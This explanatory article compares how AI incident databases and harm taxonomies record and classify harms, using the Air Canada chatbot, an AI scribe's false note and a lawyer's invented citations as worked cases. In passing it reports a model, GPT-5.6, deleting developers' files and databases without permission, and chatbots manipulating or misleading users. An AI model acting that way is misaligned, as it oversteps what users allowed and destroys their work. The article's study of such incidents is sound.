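# How harms from generative AI incidents are classified, and what the incidents show about users losing agency

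## What counts as an AI incident, and who records them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence system reportedly led to harm. Examples include a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and police arresting an innocent person because of a mistaken facial recognition match. Since the late 2010s, several organisations have recorded such events in public databases so that developers and officials can learn from past failures, much as aviation regulators keep registers of accidents. Three of these databases cover AI in general: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

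Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video, and includes chatbots, image generators and voice cloners. It fits a little awkwardly in a register of accidents, because the tool behind a harm may not have malfunctioned. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a scam that uses a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person. The scam is an incident even though the generator did what its makers built it to do.

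### Harm, risk, hazard and incident

Harm is damage to people, their interests, their property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly have led to harm but is not known to have done so. A harm taxonomy is a fixed set of defined categories for sorting harms.

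Published taxonomies often blur these terms. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, note that a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe causes harm only when something else goes wrong. They also suspect that companies prefer the word "risk" because it makes present damage sound speculative, but their article is an op-ed and offers no evidence about motive. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition that includes near misses.

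The databases treat near misses differently. Suppose a scammer clones a relative's voice, and a bank employee steps in when the victim is about to transfer money. Atherton and McGregor classify this as a near harm, which the AIID counts as an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an event as an incident only if it directly or indirectly leads to harm, and as a hazard if it could have led to harm but didn't. The attempted scam would therefore be a hazard under the OECD's definitions if nobody was harmed.

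Practice does not always match this position. In November 2026 scammers in Kastoria, Greece, used an AI-generated voice to impersonate an elderly couple's daughter. The mother noticed inconsistencies and locked the perpetrator in a room, and the couple lost no money. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* nevertheless labelled the event an incident. In the automatically generated explanation beside the label, the attempt itself is enough, though the couple's distress could also justify the label (the listed harm type is "psychological").

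### The AI Incident Database

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AIID. Its founders took inspiration from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, a shared catalogue of software security flaws, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The AIID defines an incident as a case where an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment.

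In that definition, "alleged" means that editors record what public sources claim or establish, without ruling on whether it is true. "Implicated" means that the system played an important part in the chain of events. Editors check this by asking whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system need not be the only or main cause.

An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked. Editors also leave out forecasts, laboratory demonstrations, routine outages and general criticism of a product.

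A wrong answer from a chatbot does not qualify as an incident by itself either. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for something more, such as reliance on the answer, repeated harmful interaction, psychological injury or an unauthorised action. The rule is sensible for a database of events, but it makes the database less useful for studying users' judgment, because editors have no event to record when someone's opinions drift over months of conversation without a crisis.

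The AIID can record reports that fall short of an incident as "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that it added this category after a backlog of unsuitable submissions built up in its review queue. Paeth and colleagues regard issues as the counterpart of OECD hazards and planned to harmonise the two, but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue". The categories match only loosely, because the AIID counts near harms as incidents.

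The AI Incident Database (AIID) held a little over 750 incidents in 2024. By November 2026 it held about 1,600, based on the set classified by the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The newest entry that month was Incident 1812, but that number is higher than the true total because editors retire duplicate records. In January, McGregor (2026) reported in *Funding the AIID* that the database's incident records were based on more than 5,000 source documents.

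Anyone may submit a report, but very few people process them. The AI Incident Database's *About* page listed two incident editors in July 2026, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, and credited Atherton with 902 new incidents. The next largest entry, "Anonymous", had 156. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of that month, so Atherton had contributed more than half of the collection.

### The AIAAIC Repository

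AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Charlie Pownall founded it and is its managing editor. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later became an open, public-interest resource.

AIAAIC has a wider scope than the AIID, covering ordinary algorithms and automation as well as AI, and controversies as well as incidents. Members of the public submit cases through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check them against a user guide. According to the form, AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm, but also in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. A public row over an undisclosed scoring algorithm could therefore qualify before anyone has identified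 a victim, whereas the AIID's editors would want a specific event and an affected party.

### The OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor instead uses software to gather and sort reports. It draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day relate to AI. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, discards those that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.

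The models then classify each article separately. If most of the articles about an event receive a different label, the event takes that label. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles and fills in fields such as harm type, severity and the people affected. Finally, the software compares the summary with existing ones and merges those that seem to describe the same event. Articles that appear more than four days after the event are likely to become a separate entry.

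For the OECD an incident must lead to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these.

The monitor is by far the largest of the collections whose size is known. According to the OECD's page, it had about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 12 November 2026 and about 19,533 on 2 December, an increase of roughly 30 a day.

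The OECD's total is about twelve times the AIID's, but it includes hazards as well as incidents, and the OECD's models apply the term "hazard" broadly. Entries for 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could collapse global asset values, and Nvidia and SpaceX's announcement of an orbital data centre. The AIID's editors would normally exclude both because neither involves an event in which someone was harmed or narrowly escaped harm.

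Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. In July 2026, several developers complained that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. A single OECD entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), covers these complaints. The AI Incident Database lists the reported deletions of a start-up founder's home directory and a software engineer's production database as separate incidents, though both appear to belong to the same wave of complaints.

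### From a news story to an edited record

On 14 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC published a story about a patient's first appointment with a urologist. She had agreed to let an AI scribe, software that turns a consultation into written notes, transcribe the conversation. The scribe added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. By 18 September the story was on the front page of the AI Incident Database as Incident 1695. Atherton and McGregor describe the procedure that takes a story like this one from submission to finished record:

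1. Someone submits the article, with its web address, headline, author, publication date and full text. At this stage it is a "report", meaning a piece of evidence.
2. An editor asks whether there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, a harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The scribe story passes without much trouble. The false claim would probably not have entered the notes without the software, and a false statement about drug use in a medical record is more than an inconvenience.
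3. The editor searches for an existing incident. If another newspaper had already covered the same patient, ABC's article would join that incident as a second report. If the same scribe made a similar error about somebody else, the new case could become a "variant", a distinct event with the same system and similar causes and harms.
4. The editor writes the incident record: a cautious title, a neutral description of about 500 characters, and separate fields for the system, its developer, whoever deployed it and whoever it harmed. The date should be that of the harmful event, if the sources establish it, and the publication date is a last resort. The title of Incident 1695 has the customary "Reportedly" before its verb.
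5. Annotators can then add categories from one or more taxonomies.

### Coding the harm

The last of those steps is coding, in which a person or a language model reads a report and assigns categories to it. In the AIID, the categories are layers over the incident record, and different groups maintain different layers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced one that classifies harms, and another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers technical causes. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that, out of more than 750 incidents, annotators had applied the CSET layer to 214 and the Goals, Methods, and Failures layer to 188. An analysis by CSET category at that point therefore covered less than a third of the database.

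The CSET taxonomy separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually cannot be observed directly. It also separates realised harm, which has already happened, from potential harm, which may still happen. A coder has to decide which categories apply, and one incident can involve more than one kind of harm. In the scribe case, the patient's distress is intangible and, by her account, realised. A future doctor might also refuse her a drug because of the false entry, which would be a tangible harm but is so far only a potential one.

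Annotators disagree about such cases. CSET's team refined its definitions and examples over several rounds, which reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. Intangible harms were especially hard to classify because annotators often could not tell whether the harm had occurred or only might have. Annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy record this doubt more openly by saving the relevant passage, writing down their reasoning, and marking each label as "known" or "potential".

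An incident can also carry several labels. When a Warsaw court ruled that a company had unlawfully used an AI imitation of a voice actor in its advertisements, the OECD entry listed reputational harm, harm to rights and economic harm. The shares of incidents in each category can therefore add up to well over 100%.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the AIID's incidents rather than collecting its own, so adding its totals to the AIID's would count the same events twice. A language model sorts the incidents by risk, cause, type of harm and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) justifies using models on the grounds that the growing volume of reports makes human review impractical. The team had spot-checked the results but not completed a systematic validation by November 2026.

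Harm to a person's thinking has no obvious place in some of these schemes. In December 2026, parents from eight US states sued Google, alleging among other things that its Gemini tools erode students' critical thinking. The OECD entry for the case lists the harm type as "Other".

In the OECD's entries, "autonomy level" describes how independently the machine acts, while in harm taxonomies "autonomy" refers to what a person has lost. That loss can be of control over one's likeness or creative work as well as over one's decisions, so a singer whose voice has been cloned and a user who has stopped trusting her own judgment may fall into the same category.

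## How the main taxonomies divide harm into types

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued their ticket. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price, flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and then claimed the discount. Air Canada refused because its policy ruled out claims after travel, and argued that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page explaining this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

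Moffatt lost money and also made a decision based on false information. Moffatt told the tribunal that they would not have taken a last-minute flight if they had known the full fare applied. The CSET, AIAAIC, OECD and MIT AI Risk Initiative schemes all cover the lost money in some way. They differ on whether the misinformed decision is also a harm, and the case might not count as an AI harm at all under CSET's definitions.

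### Deciding whether there was an AI harm: CSET

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, present a framework that CSET developed during a year of annotating about 100 incidents from the AIID. Four elements have to be present:

1. an entity, such as a person, a company, a place or the natural environment
2. a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced
3. a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of the system
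4. an AI system

The third element excludes some accidents that involve AI. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI didn't contribute to the crash, so Hoffmann and Frase don't count it. They count the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians. As under the AIID's rules, the AI doesn't have to malfunction or be the only cause of the harm.

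Many incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) do not meet CSET's definition of AI harm. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show that 59 of the 82 annotated incidents in the information and communication sector met the definition, but only 7 of the 15 in health and social work did.

Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm mainly because annotators agree much more about tangible harm, and most of all about deaths. In one of their hard cases, a Scottish football club's AI camera spent a match in October 2020 following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some annotators might call this an inconvenience, while others might argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

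The framework calls a realised harm a "harm event" and a potential one a "harm issue". If a self-driving car runs a red light because of the sun's angle and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. It is a harm issue if the junction is empty, because the same fault could injure someone another day. CSET's version for the AIID adds a category between these, the near miss, which would apply if a pedestrian jumped out of the way at the last second.

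CSET designed the framework for other organisations to adapt, so each has to write its own definitions of AI and of the harm categories. CSET's own adaptation for the AIID is much narrower than the general framework. It has three categories of intangible harm:

- detrimental content, such as misinformation and hate speech
- differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, such as race
- harm to civil liberties, rights or democratic norms

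It has no category for psychological harm or invasion of privacy. It also drops the distinction between events and issues for intangible harms, because AIID reports often lack the detail needed to make that distinction.

Hoffmann and Frase chose these three because they came up relatively often, interested policymakers, and were fairly easy to assess with confidence. Psychological harm had not been rare, so they probably left it out mainly because it was harder to assess. CSET's first edition, from 2021, had a category for it, and the AI Incident Database lists 18 incidents in that category, one fewer than in the largest.

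In the Air Canada case, Moffatt is an identifiable entity. The refused refund fits CSET's definition of financial loss, which covers being unable to keep, have or get something monetary, and the loss actually happened. The link is direct, since with a correct answer Moffatt would have claimed before travelling or stayed at home. Annotators might also select "detrimental content", because the AI Incident Database's coding questions include misinformation under that heading. They would have no category for the decision Moffatt made because of the misinformation.

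It is unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot meets the AI system element. CSET's version for the AIID excludes rule-based programs, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer service bots still chose from scripted answers. If Air Canada's did too, a CSET annotator would find no AI harm, even though Moffatt's financial loss would be the same.

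### Sorting harms in detail: AIAAIC

AIAAIC has a wider scope, so it could include the case regardless of what the chatbot ran on. Its taxonomy is also much more detailed than CSET's. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) report in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that more than 25 volunteers had worked on the AIAAIC taxonomy since June 2023, drawing on over 1,500 cases in the AIAAIC Repository. The repository had become hard to manage under its old classification, partly because generative AI was producing new kinds of harm.

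The new taxonomy has nine harm types, which divide into 69 specific harms:

- autonomy (4 specific harms), such as impersonation and loss of copyright
- physical (4), such as bodily injury
- psychological (11), such as addiction and trauma
- reputational (2), such as defamation
- financial and business (7), such as loss of earnings
- human rights and civil liberties (11), such as discrimination and loss of privacy
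- societal and cultural (15), such as job losses and plagiarism
- political and economic (7), such as electoral interference
- environmental (8), such as carbon emissions

Annotators can assign as many specific harms as they find. They mark a harm as "actual" if public sources explicitly state that it occurred, and as "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely to occur.

This arrangement puts harms to a person's judgment under several types. Agency loss is an autonomy harm, but over-reliance and manipulation are psychological, and loss of critical thinking is societal and cultural. Someone who counted only autonomy harms would miss the psychological and societal ones. They would also include many cases that have little to do with judgment, because the other three autonomy harms concern people's identity, likeness and intellectual property.

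The working group tested its drafts in nine rounds between February and April 2024, producing over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, or about 26 per incident. After each round the members looked for incidents that had divided them and revised the definitions. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement that would arise by chance:

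alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the annotators agreed no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agreed less than that.

Correcting for chance matters most for rare categories. Suppose two annotators check ten incidents for autonomy harm. Both find it in one incident, neither finds it in seven, and they disagree about the other two, so they agree 80% of the time. But only 4 of their 20 judgments were "present", and if the judgments were shuffled at random, the annotators would disagree about only 34% of the incidents on average. Alpha is therefore 1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.34), or about 0.41. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones.

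Abercrombie and colleagues expected the average alpha to rise towards 1 as they improved the definitions, but they published no values. All the annotators belonged to the group that wrote the taxonomy, so their thousand annotations are weak evidence that a newcomer would apply the categories in the same way.

An AIAAIC annotator could confidently record Moffatt's financial loss as actual, because a tribunal quantified it. The annotator could also argue for agency loss, which covers loss of the ability to make informed decisions, because Moffatt decided to fly because of a false statement. But an annotator who wants a source to state the harm explicitly might leave agency loss out, since the dispute was about money.

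Over-reliance fits poorly because AIAAIC defines it as an "unfettered and/or obsessive" belief in a system, and the tribunal found it reasonable for Moffatt to trust the airline's website. Air Canada's embarrassment is also hard to classify, because the reputational harms involve false, misleading or unfair changes in how people see an organisation, and this change was arguably deserved.

### Grading severity: the OECD

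AIAAIC's taxonomy does not grade the severity of harms, and Hoffmann and Frase left severity for future work. The OECD has treated severity and type as separate dimensions since its 2023 *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*.

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) proposed a scale of events that runs from hazards and serious hazards, through incidents and serious incidents, to AI disasters. An AI disaster disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources.

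The OECD divides harm into broad types: physical, psychological, reputational, economic (including property), environmental, public interest and human rights. It also classifies harm by who or what suffered it. In 2025 the OECD brought these dimensions into a common reporting framework of 29 criteria, which also cover the AI system and the circumstances of its use. The framework lets countries describe incidents in the same way but does not oblige anyone to report them.

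Entries in the OECD's monitor are less informative about severity than this scale might suggest. In April 2026 the monitor recorded a Finnish study linking prolonged use of Replika, a companion chatbot, to worsening anxiety, depression and social isolation. The entry lists the affected stakeholders as "consumers", the harm type as "psychological" and the severity as "AI incident". The severity label distinguishes the event from a hazard but doesn't indicate how badly the users suffered.

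Air Canada's entry under this scheme would probably look similar, with "economic" as the harm type. To call the case an incident, a coder would have to treat a lost refund as harm to property. The OECD's definition covers legal obligations only for certain kinds of rights, and a misled customer's claim doesn't obviously belong there. Moffatt's decision would appear in the case summary, if at all, and a search by harm type would not find it.

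### Separating risk from harm: MIT

The MIT AI Risk Initiative applies one classification to risks and another to harms. The first comes from its AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, its causal taxonomy sorts risks in three ways:

- **Entity:** whether an AI system or a human caused the risk
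- **Intent:** whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal
- **Timing:** whether the risk arose before or after deployment

Each also has an "other" option. A separate domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity (3 subdomains)
2. Privacy and security (2)
3. Misinformation (2)
4. Malicious actors (3)
5. Human-computer interaction (2)
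6. Socioeconomic and environmental risks (6)
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations (6)

Anyone comparing figures from different sources needs to check which version of the taxonomy each source uses. The AI Incident Database (AIID) uses an older version with 23 subdomains, which predates the addition of risks from interactions between AI systems. The numbering has also changed, so subdomain 4.3 covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation in the AIID's version but cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in the current one.

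The Air Canada case is fairly easy to code by cause as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The best domain category is 3.1, "false or misleading information", which includes material harm to people who make decisions based on false beliefs. But the case could also belong in 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", or in 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", because the chatbot got a simple policy wrong. The language model that classifies incidents for MIT's tracker has to assign just one category. In its June 2026 pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative suggested scoring the relevance of every category instead, which would suit a case like this better.

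None of these codes records that Moffatt lost money. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, added a scale of harm severity to the tracker because the risk domains had no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or damage to property. He based the scale's ten original categories on CSET's taxonomy. Five cover tangible harms: injury to people, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover intangible harms: toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment of different groups, invasion of privacy, and harm to people's rights or to democratic norms.

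A language model first summarised the incident and listed the harms, then rated the severity of each harm from that list alone. Mylius kept the original articles out of the rating step because their commentary had led to misclassifications. The scale at first ran from 0 to 10, but the AI Incident Tracker (2025) switched to five levels that June to simplify scoring. The levels are not comparable between categories, so a 3 for financial loss is not necessarily as bad as a 3 for privacy.

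The lowest level, "negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If the model rated a loss of C$650.88 as negligible, which seems quite possible, the severity data would not distinguish Moffatt from someone who lost nothing.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative expanded the scale from ten categories to 13, probably in the second half of 2026, by adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, harm to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Reviewers in the pilot study, published on 30 June, rated ten types of harm, and the tracker data analysed in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), from September, also had ten. The initiative's page for browsing individual incidents still refers to ten.

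The initiative's description of the scale doesn't explain the additions, but the old categories had clear gaps. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested rules for deciding which incidents need an international response, using harm categories from the MIT taxonomy. One of their ten test cases, on psychological harm from conversations with chatbots, reached level 3 in several categories but level 4, "severe", in none, because distress and emotional dependence did not match the existing descriptions of severity. The test was small and the researchers were applying their own rules, but a separate psychological category would partly fix the problem.

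Demand for an epistemic category may have come from the AI Incident Database (AIID). In a review of incidents from August to October 2025, its editors wrote that they had begun to track "epistemic integrity harms" more actively, referring to synthetic images so convincing that viewers have little chance to doubt them. For child sexual exploitation, the closest of the ten original categories was toxic or malicious content, which also included hate speech.

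The epistemic category could cover Moffatt's false belief about the refund. But the tracker's model might not apply it to one wrong answer given to one customer, especially if the category is mainly for deepfakes and propaganda.

| Scheme | Likely coding of the Air Canada case | What the coding loses |
|---|---|---|
| CSET (version for the AIID) | Financial loss, possibly detrimental content; no AI harm if the chatbot was rule-based | The misinformed decision, and possibly the whole case |
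| AIAAIC | Actual financial loss, arguably agency loss | How severe the loss was |
| OECD | Economic harm to a consumer, labelled "AI incident" | The misinformed decision and the size of the loss |
| MIT | Risk: AI, unintentional, post-deployment, false or misleading information. Harm: low financial loss, possibly epistemic harm | The other risk subdomains that fit |

### Which schemes include autonomy

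Abercrombie and colleagues compared AIAAIC's taxonomy with eight others and found an autonomy category in four of the nine. The four are AIAAIC's, one from the US privacy organisation EPIC, one by Sony researchers on speech generators, and SHAS, a taxonomy of the social harms of algorithms based on a survey of 172 papers. Abercrombie's team found no such category in the taxonomies of the OECD, CSET, the Alan Turing Institute and Microsoft, or in TASRA, which deals with risks to society as a whole.

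Their comparison is wrong or out of date in places. It shows the OECD's scheme as having no category for financial or environmental harm, although the OECD's current definition of an incident includes harm to property and the environment. The entry for the Alan Turing Institute is also questionable. David Leslie's 2019 guide for the institute lists the denial of individual autonomy, recourse and rights among the potential harms of AI, though he was mostly concerned with people who cannot challenge an automated decision. A tick in the comparison also doesn't always mean a top-level category. In SHAS, for example, loss of agency is one of several items under interpersonal harm.

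The comparison is still right about CSET and the OECD on autonomy. CSET's annotations have an "autonomy" field, but like the OECD's, it describes the AI system. A CSET annotator would probably give Air Canada's chatbot the highest level because it answered customers without human oversight. That rating would not mean that Moffatt, one of those customers, had a high level of autonomy.

Some newer schemes do treat harm to autonomy as its own type. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of AI incidents involving children, has an autonomy category with 135 coded harms. Among harms to the children themselves, only harm to representation, dignity and social identity (475) and psychological harm (409) were more common.

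The comparison does not include MIT's scheme because the first version of the MIT repository only appeared in August 2024 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). The scheme lists "loss of human agency and autonomy" as a subdomain of risk (5.2), but has no equivalent among its 13 categories of harm. The tracker's model assigns each incident to a single subdomain, so a search for 5.2 would not find the Air Canada case if the model had filed it under false or misleading information, even though that subdomain's definition also refers to false beliefs that undermine users' autonomy.

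## Which harms generative AI incidents cause, and how they arise

The databases hold more cases of people deliberately using generative AI to deceive, rob or humiliate others than cases like Air Canada's, in which a chatbot misled a customer without anyone intending it. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 generative AI incidents and found malicious use in 198 and hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, in 56.

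The seven researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the AIID with the AIAAIC Repository and picked out by hand the incidents where a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because software compiles it and because it defines incidents more broadly. Megan Li and Wendy Bickersteth then coded every incident for four things:

- the type of output (text, image, audio, video or a mixture)
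- up to two kinds of stakeholder who suffered harm
- up to two harms
- every failure mode that contributed, meaning the technical fault, design choice or human use through which the system came to cause harm

The two coders practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled all their disagreements by discussion. If an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the two most severe. If a report was unclear about whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered as a result.

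### The twelve categories of harm

Nine of the study's 12 categories are AIAAIC's harm types. Li and colleagues took two more, informational harm and "representation and toxicity", from a taxonomy of generative AI by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. They added the twelfth, privacy and security, because both schemes listed a privacy violation as one specific harm rather than a category.

| Category | Codes | Most common specific harm |
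|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Informational | 84 | Spreading misconceptions or false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdening ecosystems (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
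| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyberattacks, and exclusion from decisions about one's data (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution, and excessive energy use (1 each) |

The codes add up to 802, or about 1.6 per incident. The paper reports 41 specific harms, although the chart in the published version lists 48.

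Some categories mostly contain a different kind of harm from the one their names suggest. "Autonomy" consists almost entirely of impersonation and loss of rights over one's work or likeness. Two thirds of the psychological codes are for sexualisation, and the typical case is a pornographic image made of someone without their knowledge. Far fewer codes are for chatbots affecting their users' minds. Coercion or manipulation has four codes, and over-reliance and addiction have one each.

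"Loss of creativity or critical thinking", a societal and cultural harm, has 19 codes. The label covers the displacement of human creative work as well as damage to people's judgment, so the number of cases involving damaged judgment could be much lower.

Li and colleagues found one harm that earlier taxonomies did not include, which they called "overburdening ecosystems" and applied 26 times. It occurs when AI-generated material swamps a place meant for human work, such as a magazine's submissions page or a job application portal. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that their editors could not keep up and closed submissions. Earlier taxonomies covered the gradual loss of human creativity as machines take over creative work, while the new category covers the immediate burden on people who have to separate human submissions from AI-generated ones. The new category suits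 an incident database better because this burden can lead to events with a specific date, such as a magazine closing submissions.

### Fourteen ways to fail

Li and colleagues based their list of failure modes on a taxonomy by Deborah Raji and colleagues, which deals with engineering failures. That was not enough for generative AI, because many of the incidents depended on what people did with a system that worked. The final list has 14 failure modes, grouped by the stage at which they arise:

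- **Design (112 incidents):** problematic data collection and use (86), poor-quality training data (25), resource demands (3)
- **Development and evaluation (118):** hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), lack of robustness against adversarial prompting (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of commonsense reasoning (2)
- **Release (9):** unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about what the model can and cannot do (3)
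- **Use (301):** malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7)

An incident can involve two failures from the same stage, so the individual figures sometimes add up to more than the stage total.

Of the four kinds of use, malicious use means someone set out to harm others. Use is "undisclosed or unwelcome" when people expected human skill or labour and got a machine's output, as when a publisher puts AI art on a book cover. "Improper use" means the user failed to properly check AI output in work that requires professional training or has to meet industry standards. In "contested use", nobody is sure whether AI was involved, and the harm may come from a false accusation, such as a claim that a student cheated.

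Use-related failures appear in 60% of the incidents. An incident can have failures at several stages, and news reports rarely establish which was decisive, so users did not necessarily cause 60% of the harm. In their May 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues often wrote that failures "precipitated" harms. In the version published that October, they changed this to "associated with" in many places and described their analysis as strictly correlative.

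### The Colorado lawyer

Zachariah Crabill, a lawyer in Colorado Springs, filed a motion that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The court denied the motion, and Crabill faced legal repercussions. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth's conference presentation of the study, uses this case (AIID Incident 615) to show how the coding works.

They start with how the harm arose and choose two failure modes, hallucination and improper use. ChatGPT made up the cases, and Crabill submitted them without checking that they existed. Both failures were necessary, because Crabill's carelessness might have had no consequences if ChatGPT had cited real cases, and the invented cases would not have reached the court if he had looked them up.

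Next they code the harm as both reputational harm and harm to human rights and civil liberties. The specific harm in the second category is probably erosion of due process, which accounts for 13 of that category's 14 codes.

Finally, they code who suffered the harm. They classify Crabill as an individual end user and his client as an individual beyond the end user. The client may not have used ChatGPT but depended on a motion that Crabill had written with its help.

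The coders recorded Crabill's misplaced trust in ChatGPT only as a cause, under "improper use". The harms they recorded are its consequences for his reputation and his client's rights. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce said she had not realised ChatGPT could hallucinate. She had arguably lost the ability to make an informed decision about her own filing, but the scheme leads coders towards recording the damage in court. This may be one reason over-reliance has only one code as a harm.

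### Which failures go with which harms

Malicious use was the most common failure mode in four categories of harm: autonomy, political and economic, psychological, and financial and business. In all four, it mostly involved deepfakes. Scammers imitated company executives to get money, political operatives fabricated images of opponents and voters, and blackmailers threatened people with fake sexual images. Li and Bickersteth describe two men in China who used an app to turn high-definition photographs into moving faces that fooled the tax administration's facial recognition system. The men then issued fake invoices and defrauded the administration of 500 million yuan (about $76 million).

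Other categories depend more on how developers build their systems or how those systems behave. Privacy and security harms that coincided with problematic data collection mostly came from developers gathering personal data without consent, often by copying it from the web. Li and Bickersteth give the example of OpenAI transcribing over a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. The harm to the people in the videos did not depend on anyone using GPT-4. All but one of the incidents in which human rights harms coincided with hallucination involved false information in court, like Crabill's.

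Incidents of societal and cultural harm often involved undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI, but they were more varied. They included disputes over AI images that replaced artists' work and cases of students using AI to cheat.

How incidents arose also varied with the type of output. Text systems were involved in 219 incidents, image systems in 93, video in 76, audio in 49 and systems with several kinds of output in 62. Hallucination was a prevalent failure for text, while malicious use was the most common problem for every other type of output. A cloned voice, for example, is useful to a fraudster because the cloning system works well. Testing models for accuracy would therefore do little to prevent most harm from images, audio and video.

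In 2024, Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues classified 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' findings to generative AI. Some of it could also come from the method, because De Miguel Velázquez's team used a different set of categories and had language models classify the incidents.

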